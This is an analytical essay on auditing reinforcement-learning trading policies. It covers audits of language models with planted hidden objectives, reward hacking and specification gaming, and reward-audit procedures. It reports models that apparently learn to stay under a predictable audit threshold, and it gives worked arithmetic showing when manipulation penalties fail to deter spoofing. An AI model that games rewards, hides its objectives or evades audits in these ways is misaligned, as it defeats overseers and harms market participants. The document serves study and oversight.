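Two cases help explain this. In one model with a planted scepticism towards AI regulation, the auditor found the behaviour through conversation in only one of 16 runs. Sheshadri and colleagues then added a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity down into features that people can often name. It showed features related to AI regulation, the auditor asked about the subject, and the auditor succeeded in eight runs. But a tool that doesn't need the weights, and works by forcing the model's replies to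 begin with chosen words, led to success in 15. In the model that cheated on programming problems, the autoencoder showed features related to the format of such problems. The auditor asked general questions about coding and never discovered the cheating. The features were relevant, but the auditor still had to think of the right hypothesis, as would a reader who sees "current position" in the manipulator's list.

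These results are a reason not to assume that access to the weights is enough to identify what a model optimises for, though they may not carry over to trading. The most successful tools make a model produce text, which a small network that outputs only quotes cannot do. A more capable auditor might also make better use of internal evidence, as Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge. But they planted their behaviours deliberately and narrowly, which may make them easier to find than an objective that emerges gradually while a policy learns from profit.

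No one appears to have published a study that trains probes on a trading network, or that plants an objective in one and asks auditors to find it. Aldridge and colleagues come closest, since they know their agents' rewards, but nobody had to guess them. Their agents are small enough that such an experiment would take little compute. Researchers could train several dozen policies, half of them with a turnover bonus, and give the weights to one group of auditors and only the trades to another. Auditors might detect this bonus from the trades alone, because frequent trading is easy to see. A harder test would plant an objective that changes the policy's trades only in a crash, and give both groups records only from ordinary markets.

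## The view that the reward and training record come first

An auditor with the reward code for Aldridge and colleagues' "manipulator" would find its turnover bonus in a minute, instead of guessing it from a list of influential inputs. With the market maker's reward code, the surveillance team in the earlier example would not have had to infer the inventory charge.

Reward code is usually short, and its developers wrote it to be read and maintained. A network may contain millions of weights, and nobody chose any of them individually. Somebody did choose $\lambda$, however, so a supervisor can ask who set it at 0.00002, why, and with whose approval, and the firm has to answer for that choice.

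The rest of the training record shows what the policy had a chance to learn. Suppose the developers trained it only on recordings of past order books, in which the other traders cannot react to its orders. The policy can't have learned from those recordings that spoofing is profitable. If it now sends orders that look like spoofing, the auditor should look for another cause, such as further learning during live trading. The auditor can use the record this way without assuming that the policy pursues the reward it was trained on.

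### The records that the AFM wants firms to keep

The April 2026 report by the AFM, the Dutch supervisor, is the clearest official statement of this view. It concludes that human choices built into AI systems shape market integrity, especially through the models' objectives and constraints. The AFM is concerned about "specification gaming", in which an algorithm scores well by exploiting gaps in how its developers defined success. One of its examples is a self-learning algorithm that meets its target by discovering spoofing through trial and error. This can happen without anyone at the firm intending it.

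The AFM therefore wants firms to be able to show that their safeguards still work after deployment and after retraining. It proposes minimum documentation standards for model versions, retraining history, changes to the objective function and interventions. Interventions are easy to overlook. If traders switched the market maker off whenever its inventory passed 5,000 shares, its order records would contain no evidence of what it would have done next, and the auditor would need a log of interventions to find out why that evidence is missing.

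These proposals come from a study that the AFM calls exploratory, so they create no new duties. The AFM also doesn't think documents are enough. It warns that harmful behaviour can persist after integrity constraints are added to the objective, and that later training can weaken those constraints. It therefore wants regulators to monitor how models behave in live trading instead of relying on built-in constraints alone.

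### When a retrained policy needs new tests

EU rules already attach some duties to changes in an algorithm. The *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (ESMA, 2026) defines a trading strategy as decision logic, implemented through one or more algorithms, that autonomously pursues a defined trading objective. The term identifies what a firm must test, without fully describing how a policy would act. Each strategy must produce observable trading behaviour and be testable and distinguishable from the firm's others. ESMA wants a common definition because some firms might treat many instruments and venues as one strategy while others claim to have thousands. In either case, a supervisor who sees abusive orders would struggle to trace them to the logic responsible.

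ESMA's examples of objectives are market making, arbitrage and execution optimisation, which are much broader than a reward. If the firm in the running example halves $\lambda$ and retrains, the policy is still a market maker, but it will probably hold larger positions. The unchanged objective does not excuse the firm from testing, because firms have to retest after any material change, which ESMA describes as a modification that may alter an algorithm's behaviour, risk profile or compliance. They also have to approve, timestamp and record such changes. ESMA lists changes after which it would be good practice to consider retesting, including retraining or modifying machine-learning components. The list does not mention the reward, but a new reward affects a policy only once the policy is retrained.

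Suppose a firm retrains its market maker every night, and each version reacts to surplus inventory 1% less strongly than the one before. Nobody would notice the change from one day to the next, but after 60 trading days the reaction would be only $0.99^{60} \approx 55\%$ as strong as at the start. ESMA tells firms to manage the risk that minor recalibrations accumulate into a material change that nobody has tested. A sensible control is to compare each version with the last fully tested one, as well as with yesterday's.

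ESMA's briefing is not binding, and a firm that departs from it does not have to explain why. But *ESMA Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU*, by the law firm CMS, advises firms to treat the briefing as a clear statement of what supervisors expect. The underlying duties come from MiFID II, the EU's main law on investment services, and from RTS 6, a technical standard under it.

Neither text specifically addresses AI, so ESMA applies their general provisions to it. RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have at least a general understanding of how the firm's algorithms work. ESMA infers from this that the algorithms should be explainable, and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects the algorithms' decisions. It does not specify what an adequate explanation is. A reward formula would explain what the firm trained the policy to do, but not why the policy sent a particular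 order. RTS 6 also requires an annual self-assessment and validation report, and ESMA expects national supervisors to check how firms take AI into account in that report. A firm could include the results of a reward audit in it.

The EU's AI Act adds little for now. ESMA notes that the Act does not currently list AI-based algorithmic trading as a high-risk use, although the list is reviewed annually. Transparency duties may apply if a system is intended to interact directly with people, which a market maker on an exchange would rarely be.

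ESMA holds a firm fully responsible for the third-party algorithms it uses, and expects the firm's contracts to give it enough information to demonstrate compliance. When a language model trades on instructions alone, the firm's own record of the objective is the wording of those instructions. The firm should keep every version, because adding one line about a reference price changed what Tran and Yu's agents charged.

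### Reading the reward term by term

No supervisor prescribes a procedure for auditing a reward, but recent research supplies most of the steps. The auditor would first list every term with its weight and units. For the market maker, $\lambda$ is in euros per squared share. The size of the inventory charge relative to profit can change even if nobody edits the line of code that contains the charge. If a developer changes the accounts from euros to cents and leaves $\lambda$ alone, the charge becomes a hundred times weaker relative to profit. If the policy starts to act ten times a second instead of once, the program applies the charge ten times as often, while the profit over a given second stays the same.

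A real reward can have many more terms. In *Decomposable Reward Modeling and Realistic Environment Design for Reinforcement Learning-Based Forex Trading*, Saidd (2026) trained currency-trading policies on a weighted sum of eleven terms. Profit after costs has a weight of 1, drawdown (a fall from the account's previous peak) has 0.05, and forced liquidation has 2. Comparing these weights requires knowing the units of each term. Profit is measured as a fraction of the account, so if a liquidation counts as 1, its penalty equals a loss of twice the account. The program then clips the total, replacing any value beyond an upper or lower limit with that limit. If the lower limit were −1, clipping would remove half of the liquidation penalty. An auditor who read only the weights would overestimate the penalty.

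The next step is to find out how much each term contributed in practice. Saidd's program logs every term at every step, along with the total before and after clipping. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a collection of lessons from training language models, recommends the same kind of record: *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that the overall score goes up when a model games it, so the score alone can't reveal the problem. If $c_{i,t}$ is the value of term $i$ at step $t$ and $w_i$ is its weight, the term's share is

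$$\text{share}_i = \frac{\sum_t |w_i c_{i,t}|}{\sum_j \sum_t |w_j c_{j,t}|}.$$

Suppose the market maker's gains and losses over an hour add up to €900 when the auditor ignores their signs, and its inventory charges add up to €100. The charges are then 10% of the total, but this understates their effect because most of the gains and losses are price noise that cancels out. If gains exceeded losses by €150, the charges took away two-thirds of that profit, and a policy can raise its return substantially by holding less inventory. The auditor should therefore compute net totals too.

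A reward term whose share of the logged reward is zero may still have shaped the policy. In one comparison, Saidd's main policy had no forced liquidations, so the liquidation penalty would have added nothing to that log. The penalty may have taught the policy to avoid liquidation, or it may never have mattered. To find out, the auditor has to retrain the policy without the penalty.

Saidd did something similar by adding the terms in stages, and the results are a warning against predicting behaviour from a list of penalties. The Sharpe ratio, which measures return relative to its volatility, went from 0.41 with the first version of the reward to 0.24, 0.69, 0.41 and finally 0.77 with all eleven terms. Turnover fell by about a quarter between the first version and the last, as the penalties on trading would suggest. However, the full reward also penalises adding to a losing position (averaging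 down), and the policy trained on it did this more than the policy trained on the first version (0.169 against 0.121 by Saidd's measure). Saidd trained each version once and evaluated it on the training data, so the difference could be chance. Still, an auditor who reported that the firm "penalises averaging down" would have given a supervisor the wrong impression of what the policy did.

### Looking for rule-breaking that pays

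The auditor then looks for conduct that scores well but breaks the rules, and the best-scoring episodes are a good place to start. *Avalon-M1* (2026) describes audits of this kind during reinforcement learning in 147 environments, many of them apparently involving software. Every one to three days, the auditors examined 10,000 to 100,000 sessions. For the three best sessions in each environment, they reconstructed the work that had earned the score and checked what it did. They also looked for large groups of sessions with exactly the same score, which usually came from a model giving the same answer every time.

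Both checks also apply to trading. An auditor could replay the market maker's most profitable minutes with the cancelled orders included, because the reward leaves them out. A large group of episodes with a reward of exactly zero would suggest that the policy had learned not to trade, as some of Aldridge and colleagues' agents did.

High scores reveal only strategies the policy has already found. The auditor can also write a simple program that spoofs, run it in the firm's simulator and compute its reward. If the program earns more reward than an honest market maker, the reward function favours spoofing in that simulator, and the next version of the policy might learn to spoof even if the current one hasn't. This test needs the reward code and the simulator but not the network, so a firm could run it before training. The result is informative only if the simulated traders react to the order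 book much as real ones do.

### A penalty that is too small

Many developers would respond to such a result by adding a penalty for manipulation. Suppose that they subtract 2 from the reward whenever a detection program in the simulator flags a spoof. In the earlier example, spoofing earned the market maker €20 on 1,000 shares. If the developers divide all profits by 40 to keep the numbers small, this is a gain of 0.5. The penalty looks four times as large as the gain. But if the detector catches only one spoof in ten, and the policy keeps its profit either way, each spoof changes the expected reward by

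$$0.5 - 0.1 \times 2 = +0.3.$$

Training on this reward still favours spoofing. A penalty $F$ with a detection probability $p$ outweighs a gain $g$ only if $pF > g$. To discourage it, the developers would have to raise the penalty above 5 or the detection rate above 25%.

Other parts of the reward can weaken the penalty further. If the detector takes 100 steps to flag a spoof and the discount factor is 0.99, the penalty counts for only 37% of its full value when the policy acts, and it would have to exceed about 13.7 to outweigh the gain. If the program clips rewards at −1, no increase in the penalty will help, because a flag can never reduce the reward by more than about 1. The detection rate would then have to exceed 50% even without a delay. The gain can also grow while the penalty stays fixed. With 4,000 surplus shares, the same two-cent improvement is worth 2, and even certain detection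 would only cancel it out. An auditor should therefore compare the penalty with the largest gain that the position limits allow.

In theory, a penalty of 6 with 10% detection deters spoofing as much as a penalty of 60 with 1% detection. A policy that learns by trial and error may respond to them differently, because it has to spoof an average of a hundred times to incur the larger penalty once. In *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, Wang, Du and colleagues (2026) found a difference of this kind in small language models. They trained the models on scores from an imperfect automatic grader and audited a random share of the answers. An audited answer received a more reliable score, minus a fine if the first grader had overrated it by too much.

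The researchers varied the audit rate and the fine together so that their product stayed the same. Raising the audit rate from 2% to 20% increased the models' win rate in comparisons by about four percentage points, while rare audits with large fines were barely better than none. Some of this advantage may come from the reliable scores, which the models saw more often when audits were frequent. Wang and colleagues also tried a targeted audit, which checked an answer whenever the grader's score exceeded a second grader's by a fixed amount. They found slightly more answers than expected just below that threshold, which they regard as a first sign that models learn to evade a predictable rule. None of the models traded, but if a trading policy learns which order sizes the detector ignores, $p$ will fall during training, so the auditor should measure it on the finished policy.

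### Retraining to find the cause

To find out where a policy's unwanted behaviour came from, the auditor can compare the saved versions to see when it appeared, then check what changed at that point in the reward, the discount factor, the simulator or the data. Running all the versions on the same set of market states rules out market differences as the cause of any differences in their orders.

The auditor can also retrain the policy from scratch several times with different random seeds. If nine of ten new policies spoof, the cause is probably in the reward or the simulator, and a firm that merely replaces the current network will soon have the same problem. If only the original spoofs, the behaviour may be an accident of one training run. Ten new policies that do not spoof would still give little reassurance, because if 26% of training runs led to spoofing, ten runs would all avoid it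 about 5% of the time. A hundred runs may be practical for a small network. A firm that rents a large language model cannot repeat the training done before its own.

*Certifying Reward Alignment in Portfolio Reinforcement Learning* (Tavakoli, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2026) shows that, for investment portfolios, retraining can also separate a wrong reward from poor learning. The paper starts from a mandate, the objective that a client or manager has agreed, which in this case is the expected value of final wealth minus a multiple of its variance. Developers have to translate the mandate into a reward for each step, and the obvious translations can be wrong. One common version penalises the square of each gain instead of the variance. A trade with an expected profit of €3 and a standard deviation of €4 has a variance of 16, but its expected square is $16 + 3^2 = 25$, so the reward partly penalises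 expected profit.

A second error is to score each step without considering what follows. If a good return today tends to come with good prospects for tomorrow, final wealth will vary more than it would if the steps were independent, and an investor with this mandate should take smaller positions. Tavakoli and colleagues built small artificial markets with this property, where they could calculate the correct policy, and trained policies with and without a correction for the property.

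| Samples per state and period | Distance from correct policy, uncorrected reward | Distance from correct policy, corrected reward |
|---|---|---|
| 128 | 1.50 | 1.44 |
| 8,192 | 0.59 | 0.16 |

With few samples, both policies were poor and the reward hardly mattered. With 64 times as many, the corrected reward produced a policy much closer to the right one, while the uncorrected reward still produced one far from it. If a policy keeps missing its mandate however much data the developers add, the auditor should suspect the reward. Neural networks gave a similar result, with the correction reducing the average distance from the right policy by 59% over nine markets and twenty seeds.

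Outside an artificial market, nobody can usually calculate the correct policy. Tavakoli and colleagues therefore derive a limit on $\mathcal{E}$, the most that changing a single action could improve the mandate's score if the policy acted as usual afterwards. In outline, it is

$$\sqrt{\mathcal{E}} \le \epsilon_{\text{policy}} + \epsilon_{\text{reward}} + \epsilon_{\text{value}}.$$

The first term measures how far the policy falls short on the training signal it received. The second measures the gap between that signal and the one the mandate calls for, and the third covers errors in the network's estimates of future gains. Separating the terms matters because training can appear to have finished without finding a good policy. In one constructed case, the training signal had fallen to zero, yet changing one action would still have improved the score by 0.103.

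Tavakoli and colleagues also work through a decision to accept or reject a policy. Suppose the mandate allows a possible improvement of at most 0.001. From 786,432 fresh observations, the auditor can be 95% confident that the possible improvement for one trained policy is below 0.005. Because this bound is above the tolerance, the audit is inconclusive, even though the true figure in the simulator was about 0.0005, which is within the tolerance. The policy would have passed with a tolerance of 0.01. They chose these tolerances after seeing the results, and they say that a real auditor must fix them in advance.

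A profitable backtest cannot replace this kind of check. Matching the reward almost exactly to a simpler mandate did not improve the resulting portfolios' performance in a test on 432 months of US industry returns. A firm could therefore have the wrong reward for years without seeing it in its profits.

The method takes the mandate as given, so it can't reveal that the mandate itself rewards misconduct. It also assumes that the policy's trades do not affect the market, which may be reasonable for a small investor in large industries but not for a suspected spoofer. For manipulation and collusion, the auditor would have to rely on the scripted spoofing program and the comparison of penalties with gains, neither of which comes with a guarantee.

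## The view that conduct should be judged without finding the objective

Suppose two firms each run a market maker that spoofs to get a better price for its surplus shares. At the first firm, a programmer wrote the strategy, and the code shows what the orders are for. At the second, a network learned it from a reward for profit less inventory risk. The buyer of the shares overpays in both cases, but if a supervisor has to prove the purpose of the orders, the first case will be much easier. Requiring that proof gives firms a reason to prefer policies that nobody can read, and to avoid finding out what those policies optimise for.

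On this view, the supervisor should judge a trading policy by its orders and their effects, without first finding its objective. It would not need the weights or the reward code, which outsiders struggle to get. If the firm retrains its policy every night, an account of last month's objective may be out of date, but the supervisor can still assess yesterday's orders. And if the network is a collection of separate responses with no single objective, the supervisor misses nothing by not looking for one.

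### Intent in US law, signals in EU law

The US Congress banned spoofing in futures markets in 2010, defining it as "bidding or offering with the intent to cancel the bid or offer before execution". The CFTC, the US futures supervisor, explains how it applies the ban in *Antidisruptive Practices Authority* (2013). The authorities have to prove that the trader meant to cancel, and recklessness is not enough. A trader who cancels the rest of a partly filled order in good faith is not spoofing. But the CFTC refused industry requests to require an intent to manipulate as well, so the authorities need not prove that the trader meant to deceive anyone.

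Two neighbouring bans in the same statute do not require proof of intent. The first forbids traders to buy at a price above the lowest available offer or sell below the highest bid. WilmerHale's *CFTC Staff Finalizes Guidance on Anti-Disruptive Trading Practices* describes this as strict liability, so the trader's reasons are irrelevant. Under the second, reckless disregard for orderly trading is enough for a violation during the closing period, when the settlement price is fixed. Congress was willing to ban some conduct whatever its purpose, but it probably could not have done the same for cancelled orders, because honest traders cancel orders all the time.

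EU law starts from the market's side. Article 12 of the Market Abuse Regulation, formally *Regulation (EU) No 596/2014 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2014), covers any order that "gives, or is likely to give, false or misleading signals" about supply, demand or price. It expressly includes cancellations and algorithmic strategies, and this provision does not mention intent. Elsewhere in the article, the drafters did include a mental element. Someone who spreads false information through the media, for example, commits manipulation only if they "knew, or ought to have known" that it was false. (This is the wording of 2014. The European Union has amended the regulation since, and the latest consolidated version dates from June 2026.)

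The trader's purpose still matters because of an exception. An order with misleading effects is not manipulation under this provision if the trader establishes that the order was placed for legitimate reasons and conformed with an accepted market practice. The trader bears the burden of proof, so a European firm that cannot explain its policy's orders will find it hard to use the exception. In the US, by contrast, a prosecutor who cannot explain a policy's orders may lose the case.

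Whether an order is "misleading" also depends on part of the policy's strategy. A large buy order suggests that someone is willing to buy, which is false only if the policy would not let the order trade. The supervisor therefore has to know what the policy does when a seller approaches, but not its ultimate objective. An annex to the European Union's regulation lists indicators of misleading signals that supervisors must take into account, but these indicators do not necessarily amount to manipulation in themselves.

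### How prosecutors proved intent in the Coscia case

A US criminal case shows what evidence of intent looks like when the algorithm is hand-written. Judge Kenneth Ripple's opinion for a federal appeals court in *USA v. Michael Coscia* (2017) describes how Coscia, a futures trader, used two programs to move prices. In one round, he wanted to sell five copper contracts at 32755, which was above the market price. His program posted large buy orders at 32740, 32745 and 32750, and the five contracts sold. It then bid for five contracts at 32750 and posted offers to sell 184 contracts at 32770 and 32765. Once it had bought the five, it cancelled the large orders. The round took about two-thirds of a second. Coscia's programs repeated the pattern tens of thousands of times over about ten weeks in 2011, and he made $1.4 million. A jury convicted him of spoofing and commodities fraud, the trial court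 sentenced him to three years in prison, and the appeals court upheld the verdict.

Much of the evidence concerned the programs' design. Jeremiah Park, who wrote them, testified that Coscia had asked for something that would act "like a decoy" and pump the market. Park said he had designed the large orders to avoid being filled. The programs cancelled them after a set time, usually measured in milliseconds, or as soon as another trader filled part of a large order or all of the small one. When the CFTC asked Coscia why the small orders had no such protection, he replied, "That's just how it was programmed."

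The rest of the evidence came from order records. On the Chicago Mercantile Exchange, other traders filled 35.61% of Coscia's small orders and 0.08% of his large ones. Only 0.57% of his large orders stayed on the market for more than a second, compared with 65% of other high-frequency traders' large orders. Coscia objected that high-frequency traders cancel 98% of their orders, so nothing tangible distinguished him from them. Ripple replied that traders cancel legitimate orders only if something happens after they place them, while Coscia had intended from the start to cancel every large order. A jury could reasonably infer this from the evidence as a whole, even though no single piece necessarily proved it.

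### The same orders from a policy trained on profit

Suppose a network trained only on profit had sent Coscia's orders. The fill rates would be the same, but nobody would have asked for a decoy, and the programmer in Park's place could testify only about the reward and the training. The code would contain no cancellation conditions, although an auditor who could query the policy might infer them from how it responded to a partly filled large order. Coscia's answer to the CFTC would be honest, since nobody at the firm would know why the policy treated large and small orders differently.

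The remaining statistics could prove that the policy's large orders almost never trade, but the US ban on spoofing requires that someone intended to cancel them. The jurors in Coscia's case could connect the pattern to him because he had commissioned the program that produced it. With the learned policy, jurors would have the same pattern but no evidence that anyone had wanted it.

Ashton (2021), in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms*, explains why this problem is worse for spoofing than for most offences. A death can be investigated whether or not anyone intended it. Spoofing is defined partly by intent, so if an algorithm cannot have intent, it is unclear whether an offence has occurred. Prosecutors also can't treat the algorithm's owner as an accessory, because an accessory must assist someone else's crime and an algorithm cannot legally commit one.

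A court could instead look to the programmer, as the Singapore Court of Appeal did in *Quoine v B2C2*, a contract dispute that Ashton discusses. A fault at Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange emptied its order book, and B2C2's market-making program then traded at about 250 times the going rate. B2C2's programmer had set this price nine months earlier for when market data was unavailable. Quoine argued that the trades were void because they rested on a mistake that B2C2 knew or should have known about. The court reasoned that the program was deterministic, always producing the same output from the same input, and so considered what the programmer had known when he wrote it. Quoine could not show that he had designed the program to exploit mistakes, and lost.

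This reasoning does not apply well to learned policies. A finished Q-table is also deterministic, but its developers chose the reward rather than the prices. A court that asked what they had known about a particular quote would nearly always find that they had known nothing about it.

### Knowledge, recklessness and supervision

Lawyers could try to replace the missing intent with something easier to prove, such as knowledge. After a few weeks of trading, the firm's surveillance report might show that other traders fill 0.08% of the policy's large orders. A firm that reads the report and leaves the policy running can no longer claim ignorance. Leaving the report unread is also risky, because courts have sometimes treated wilful blindness to a fact as knowledge of it.

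English law goes further with oblique intent. In a standard example, someone blows up an aircraft for the insurance money, not wanting the passengers to die but knowing that their deaths are virtually certain. A jury can find that this is intent. Ashton expects oblique intent to be easier to establish for algorithms because the court doesn't have to identify all of the algorithm's aims. His companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), offers definitions that do not require knowledge of the actor's utility function, which corresponds here to the objective a policy pursues. But the CFTC's guidance does not settle whether a firm that merely knows its policy will cancel an order has the intent that the US ban requires.

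Recklessness means consciously taking a substantial and unjustifiable risk. It would not be enough to violate the US spoofing ban, though it would be enough for the ban on disrupting trading in the closing period. With automated trading, it is also unclear how to measure the risk, because its size depends on the period chosen. Suppose testers estimate a 0.001% chance that a policy will spoof in any given second. If the seconds are independent, the chance of at least one spoof is about 21% over a trading day of six and a half hours, and 99% over 20 days. A developer might cite the per-second figure to argue that the risk is negligible, while a prosecutor would cite the 20-day figure.

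The other candidate is failure to supervise. European firms already have to test their algorithms, retest them after material changes and monitor them. A supervisor could therefore penalise a firm that neglected these duties without proving what its policy was optimising for, or even that the policy had spoofed. This is probably the most practical route for now, but it would not cover a firm that carefully ran every required test and still missed the conditions in which its policy spoofs.

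Subject to national law, Article 12 also applies to individuals who take part in the decision to carry out manipulative activities for a company. For a learned policy, the closest equivalent is usually the decision to deploy it or to keep it running after a warning.

In *The Regulation of AI Trading from an AI Life Cycle Perspective*, Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl regard the present rules as obsolete. They argue that an autonomous policy may manipulate markets or collude whether or not any human intended it, and that its opacity makes it harder for firms to control and for authorities to supervise. They want rules for each stage from design to use, proportionate to the application's risk.

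Azzutti (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and Market Manipulation*, distinguishes four ways in which AI trading can lead to manipulation. Someone may manipulate the AI, the AI may cause unintended effects of a familiar kind, humans may deliberately misuse it, or it may manipulate autonomously. Intent-based rules are best suited to deliberate misuse. For the other three, Azzutti recommends a definition of manipulation centred on harm, several layers of criminal and administrative liability, and supervision based on behaviour. A harm-centred definition would let a supervisor call the second firm's orders manipulation without examining its network. The supervisor would still need liability rules to decide who is responsible.

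### Defining intent for an algorithm

Another response is to keep intent in the law and define it so that an auditor can test an algorithm for it. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, propose that an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for it once that outcome was guaranteed anyway. In a simplified form, the agent intends an outcome of action $a$ if some alternative $a'$ satisfies

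$$\mathbb{E}[U \mid a] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}[U \mid a',\ \text{outcome fixed as it would be under } a],$$

where $U$ is the agent's utility. The full definition also requires the smallest set of outcomes for which this holds, in order to exclude side effects.

In the running example, the large buy order raises other traders' bids and earns the market maker €20. Suppose the risk of someone trading with the order costs €3 on average, so posting it is worth €17. If the bids were going to rise anyway, the market maker could earn the full €20 without the order, so its purpose in posting the order is to raise the bids. For a genuine buyer, the rise in bids is a side effect. If the shares are worth €100 to the buyer and the higher bids cost it €10, posting the order is worth €90. If the bids were going to rise anyway and the buyer posted no order, it would have no shares and earn nothing.

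An auditor rarely knows a policy's utility, so Ward and colleagues also give a behavioural definition of intention, in which the auditor guarantees the outcome and checks whether the policy changes. When they asked GPT-4 whether to chew aspirin during a suspected heart attack, it told the user to call for help immediately. When they added that an ambulance was already on its way, it answered the question about aspirin. By this definition, GPT-4 had intended to get an ambulance to the user.

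The method can also give badly wrong answers. GPT-4 translated a French text on making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the text in order to teach the user to make explosives. A likelier explanation is that the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous. Similarly, an auditor who guarantees a rise in bids also changes the order book, and the trading policy may react to that change for reasons unrelated to spoofing.

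Ward and colleagues prove that the two versions of their definition agree if the agent adapts optimally to every change in its environment and changes its policy only when it gains from the change. A finished trading network does not adapt this way. If other traders are about to raise their bids anyway but the order book does not yet show it, the network will post its large order as usual. The auditor could retrain it in a simulator where the bids always rise, but the result would describe the training process and not necessarily the network that sent the orders.

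The US ban adds a difficulty because the intent to cancel must exist when the trader places the order, and a network may have no plan to cancel at that moment. Ashton's discussion of conditional intent suggests a solution. A policy that has stopped learning is arguably already committed to how it will act later, because the weights that place the order also determine when the policy will cancel it. An auditor could therefore estimate how often the policy would cancel across the situations that normally follow, instead of searching the network for a plan. Honest market makers would also have high cancellation rates, so the auditor would have to apply Ripple's distinction and check whether the policy cancels in response to new events or regardless of them.

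A convincing finding that the policy intended to cancel its orders would not by itself be enough to convict anyone, because the policy is not a legal person. Ashton sees such a finding as evidence about the owner, who would find it harder to deny knowing what the policy was doing.

### Restricting policies that nobody can explain

If opacity makes the law hard to enforce, regulators could restrict opaque policies before they trade. India's securities regulator, SEBI, took a step in this direction in February 2025 for algorithms offered to retail investors. It calls an algorithm a black box if users don't know its logic and can't replicate it. Anyone who provides a black-box algorithm has to register as a research analyst and keep a research report on it. If the logic changes, the provider has to register the algorithm again.

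This distinction concerns what users are told, not whether anyone understands the policy. Even a three-line rule is a black box if the provider keeps it secret. If a provider publishes every weight of a large network, users can replicate its trades but still not know why the network makes them. Registration after each change would also be awkward for a firm that retrains every night, if new weights count as new logic.

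A stricter regulator could require interpretable policies, at least for uses where manipulation would do the most damage. The firm could then trade with a small decision tree instead of a network. A branch that posted large orders and cancelled them as soon as the small order traded would be as easy to read as Park's code. The developers could have read it before deployment, so they could hardly deny knowing about it. Interpretability would restore much of the kind of evidence that convicted Coscia, though it would not prevent spoofing, since his programs were readable too.

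The firm might lose some performance, and a supervisor could not read a tree as large as the one Bastani and colleagues trained for a simulated robot. A ban on everything opaque would also prohibit many harmless uses, such as networks that predict volatility for a hand-written program. These drawbacks favour Azzutti, Ringe and Stiehl's proposal to match the restrictions to the risk of each use.

### Identical orders and shared effects

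The main difficulty for a rule based on conduct is that the same orders can be innocent or manipulative. Suppose a firm needs 1,000 shares to hedge another position. To be sure of getting them quickly, it posts orders for 4,000 and cancels the rest once 1,000 have traded. A spoofer posts the same orders to raise the price, but a fast seller fills 1,000 before the spoofer can cancel the rest. The two sets of messages may match to the millisecond. When the CFTC was preparing its guidance, industry groups described hedges of this kind and warned that the bans would cover legitimate trading that was "objectively indistinguishable" from the prohibited conduct.

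One reply is that other traders can't distinguish the two firms either, and raise their bids equally in both cases. A supervisor concerned only with the harm might treat both firms alike and tell the hedger to post orders for the 1,000 shares it needs. This rule would be consistent, but it would make some honest hedging slower and more expensive.

A better reply is that two firms with different strategies seldom trade in the same way for long. The spoofer will often have something to sell on the other side of the market, and over thousands of occasions its large orders will trade much less often than the hedger's. Under its guidance, the CFTC similarly separates spoofing from legitimate trading by looking at the market context, the trader's pattern of activity and how its orders fill. Supervisors applying the US and EU tests may therefore examine much the same evidence, despite the tests'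 different wording. But a policy that spoofs for ten seconds a day and changes every night may not leave enough evidence about any one version.

If supervisors turned these patterns into fixed limits, such as a minimum share of large orders that must trade, developers could add those limits to the reward. The policy might then learn to stay just inside them, as Wang and colleagues' language models seemed to do with a predictable audit threshold. Supervisors would need to vary their checks or keep some secret, which would make it harder for honest firms to know what they may do.

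Effects also become hard to attribute when several policies act at once. Suppose three market makers each post a large buy order, and other traders raise their bids by two cents if they see at least two such orders. Each firm could show that the bids would have risen by two cents without its order, although the three orders together caused the whole rise. The Shapley value would assign two-thirds of a cent to each firm. This is a reasonable way to divide a fine, but it doesn't show whether any of the firms did anything wrong, since all three might have been genuine buyers responding to the same news.

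Article 12 partly avoids this problem, because an order need only be likely to give a misleading signal. A supervisor can ask what such an order would usually lead other traders to believe, without tracing a particular price change to it. This helps less with collusion. Two market makers that both keep their spreads wide may send only orders they are willing to trade on, so their signals are accurate. Customers still pay too much, because of how each policy would respond if the other narrowed its spread.

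## Whether observed trades can single out one reward

Longer records would reduce random errors in the reward that an auditor infers from a trader's orders, but they would not show that no other reward fits. A reward is identifiable only if the available data could, in principle, single it out. To isolate the question of identifiability, suppose that the auditor has an unlimited record of a trader that never makes a mistake, and knows the trader's discount factor and exactly how the market responds to every action.

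Even this auditor cannot rule out a constant reward, one that is the same for every action in every state. It fits any behaviour, for the same reason that the reward of zero does in Ng and Russell's method. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) describe it as a pathological case. The auditor can exclude it by requiring the observed actions to be strictly better than the alternatives, but many other rewards meet that requirement, and some seem to contradict each other.

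### Two rewards for the same trades

A trader can be either flat (holding nothing) or long (holding one share). When flat, it can buy or wait, and when long, it can sell or wait. Buying costs €1, selling pays €3, waiting pays nothing, and the discount factor is 0.9. The best policy is to alternate between buying and selling. An auditor who sees only this alternation might infer the payments in the third column below. The last two columns give the return from each action if the trader follows the best policy afterwards.

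| Action | True payment | Recovered payment | Return, true reward | Return, recovered reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy when flat | −1 | 3.5 | 8.95 | 8.95 |
| Wait when flat | 0 | 0 | 8.05 | 8.05 |
| Sell when long | 3 | −2 | 11.05 | 6.05 |
| Wait when long | 0 | −0.5 | 9.95 | 4.95 |

The recovered reward leads to exactly the same trades as the original reward, although it appears to favour buying and penalise selling. The better action also has the same advantage under both rewards, about €0.9 when the trader is flat and €1.1 when it is long.

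The recovered payments come from a technique known as potential-based shaping. It gives each state a number $\Phi(s)$, its potential, and changes the reward for moving from state $s$ to state $s'$ to

$$R'(s,a,s') = R(s,a,s') + \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s).$$

Here the potential is 0 when flat and 5 when long. Buying therefore pays $-1 + 0.9 \times 5 - 0 = 3.5$, selling pays $3 + 0 - 5 = -2$, and waiting when long pays $0 + 4.5 - 5 = -0.5$. Over a whole run, the added terms cancel almost completely:

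$$\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t)\right] = -\Phi(s_0).$$

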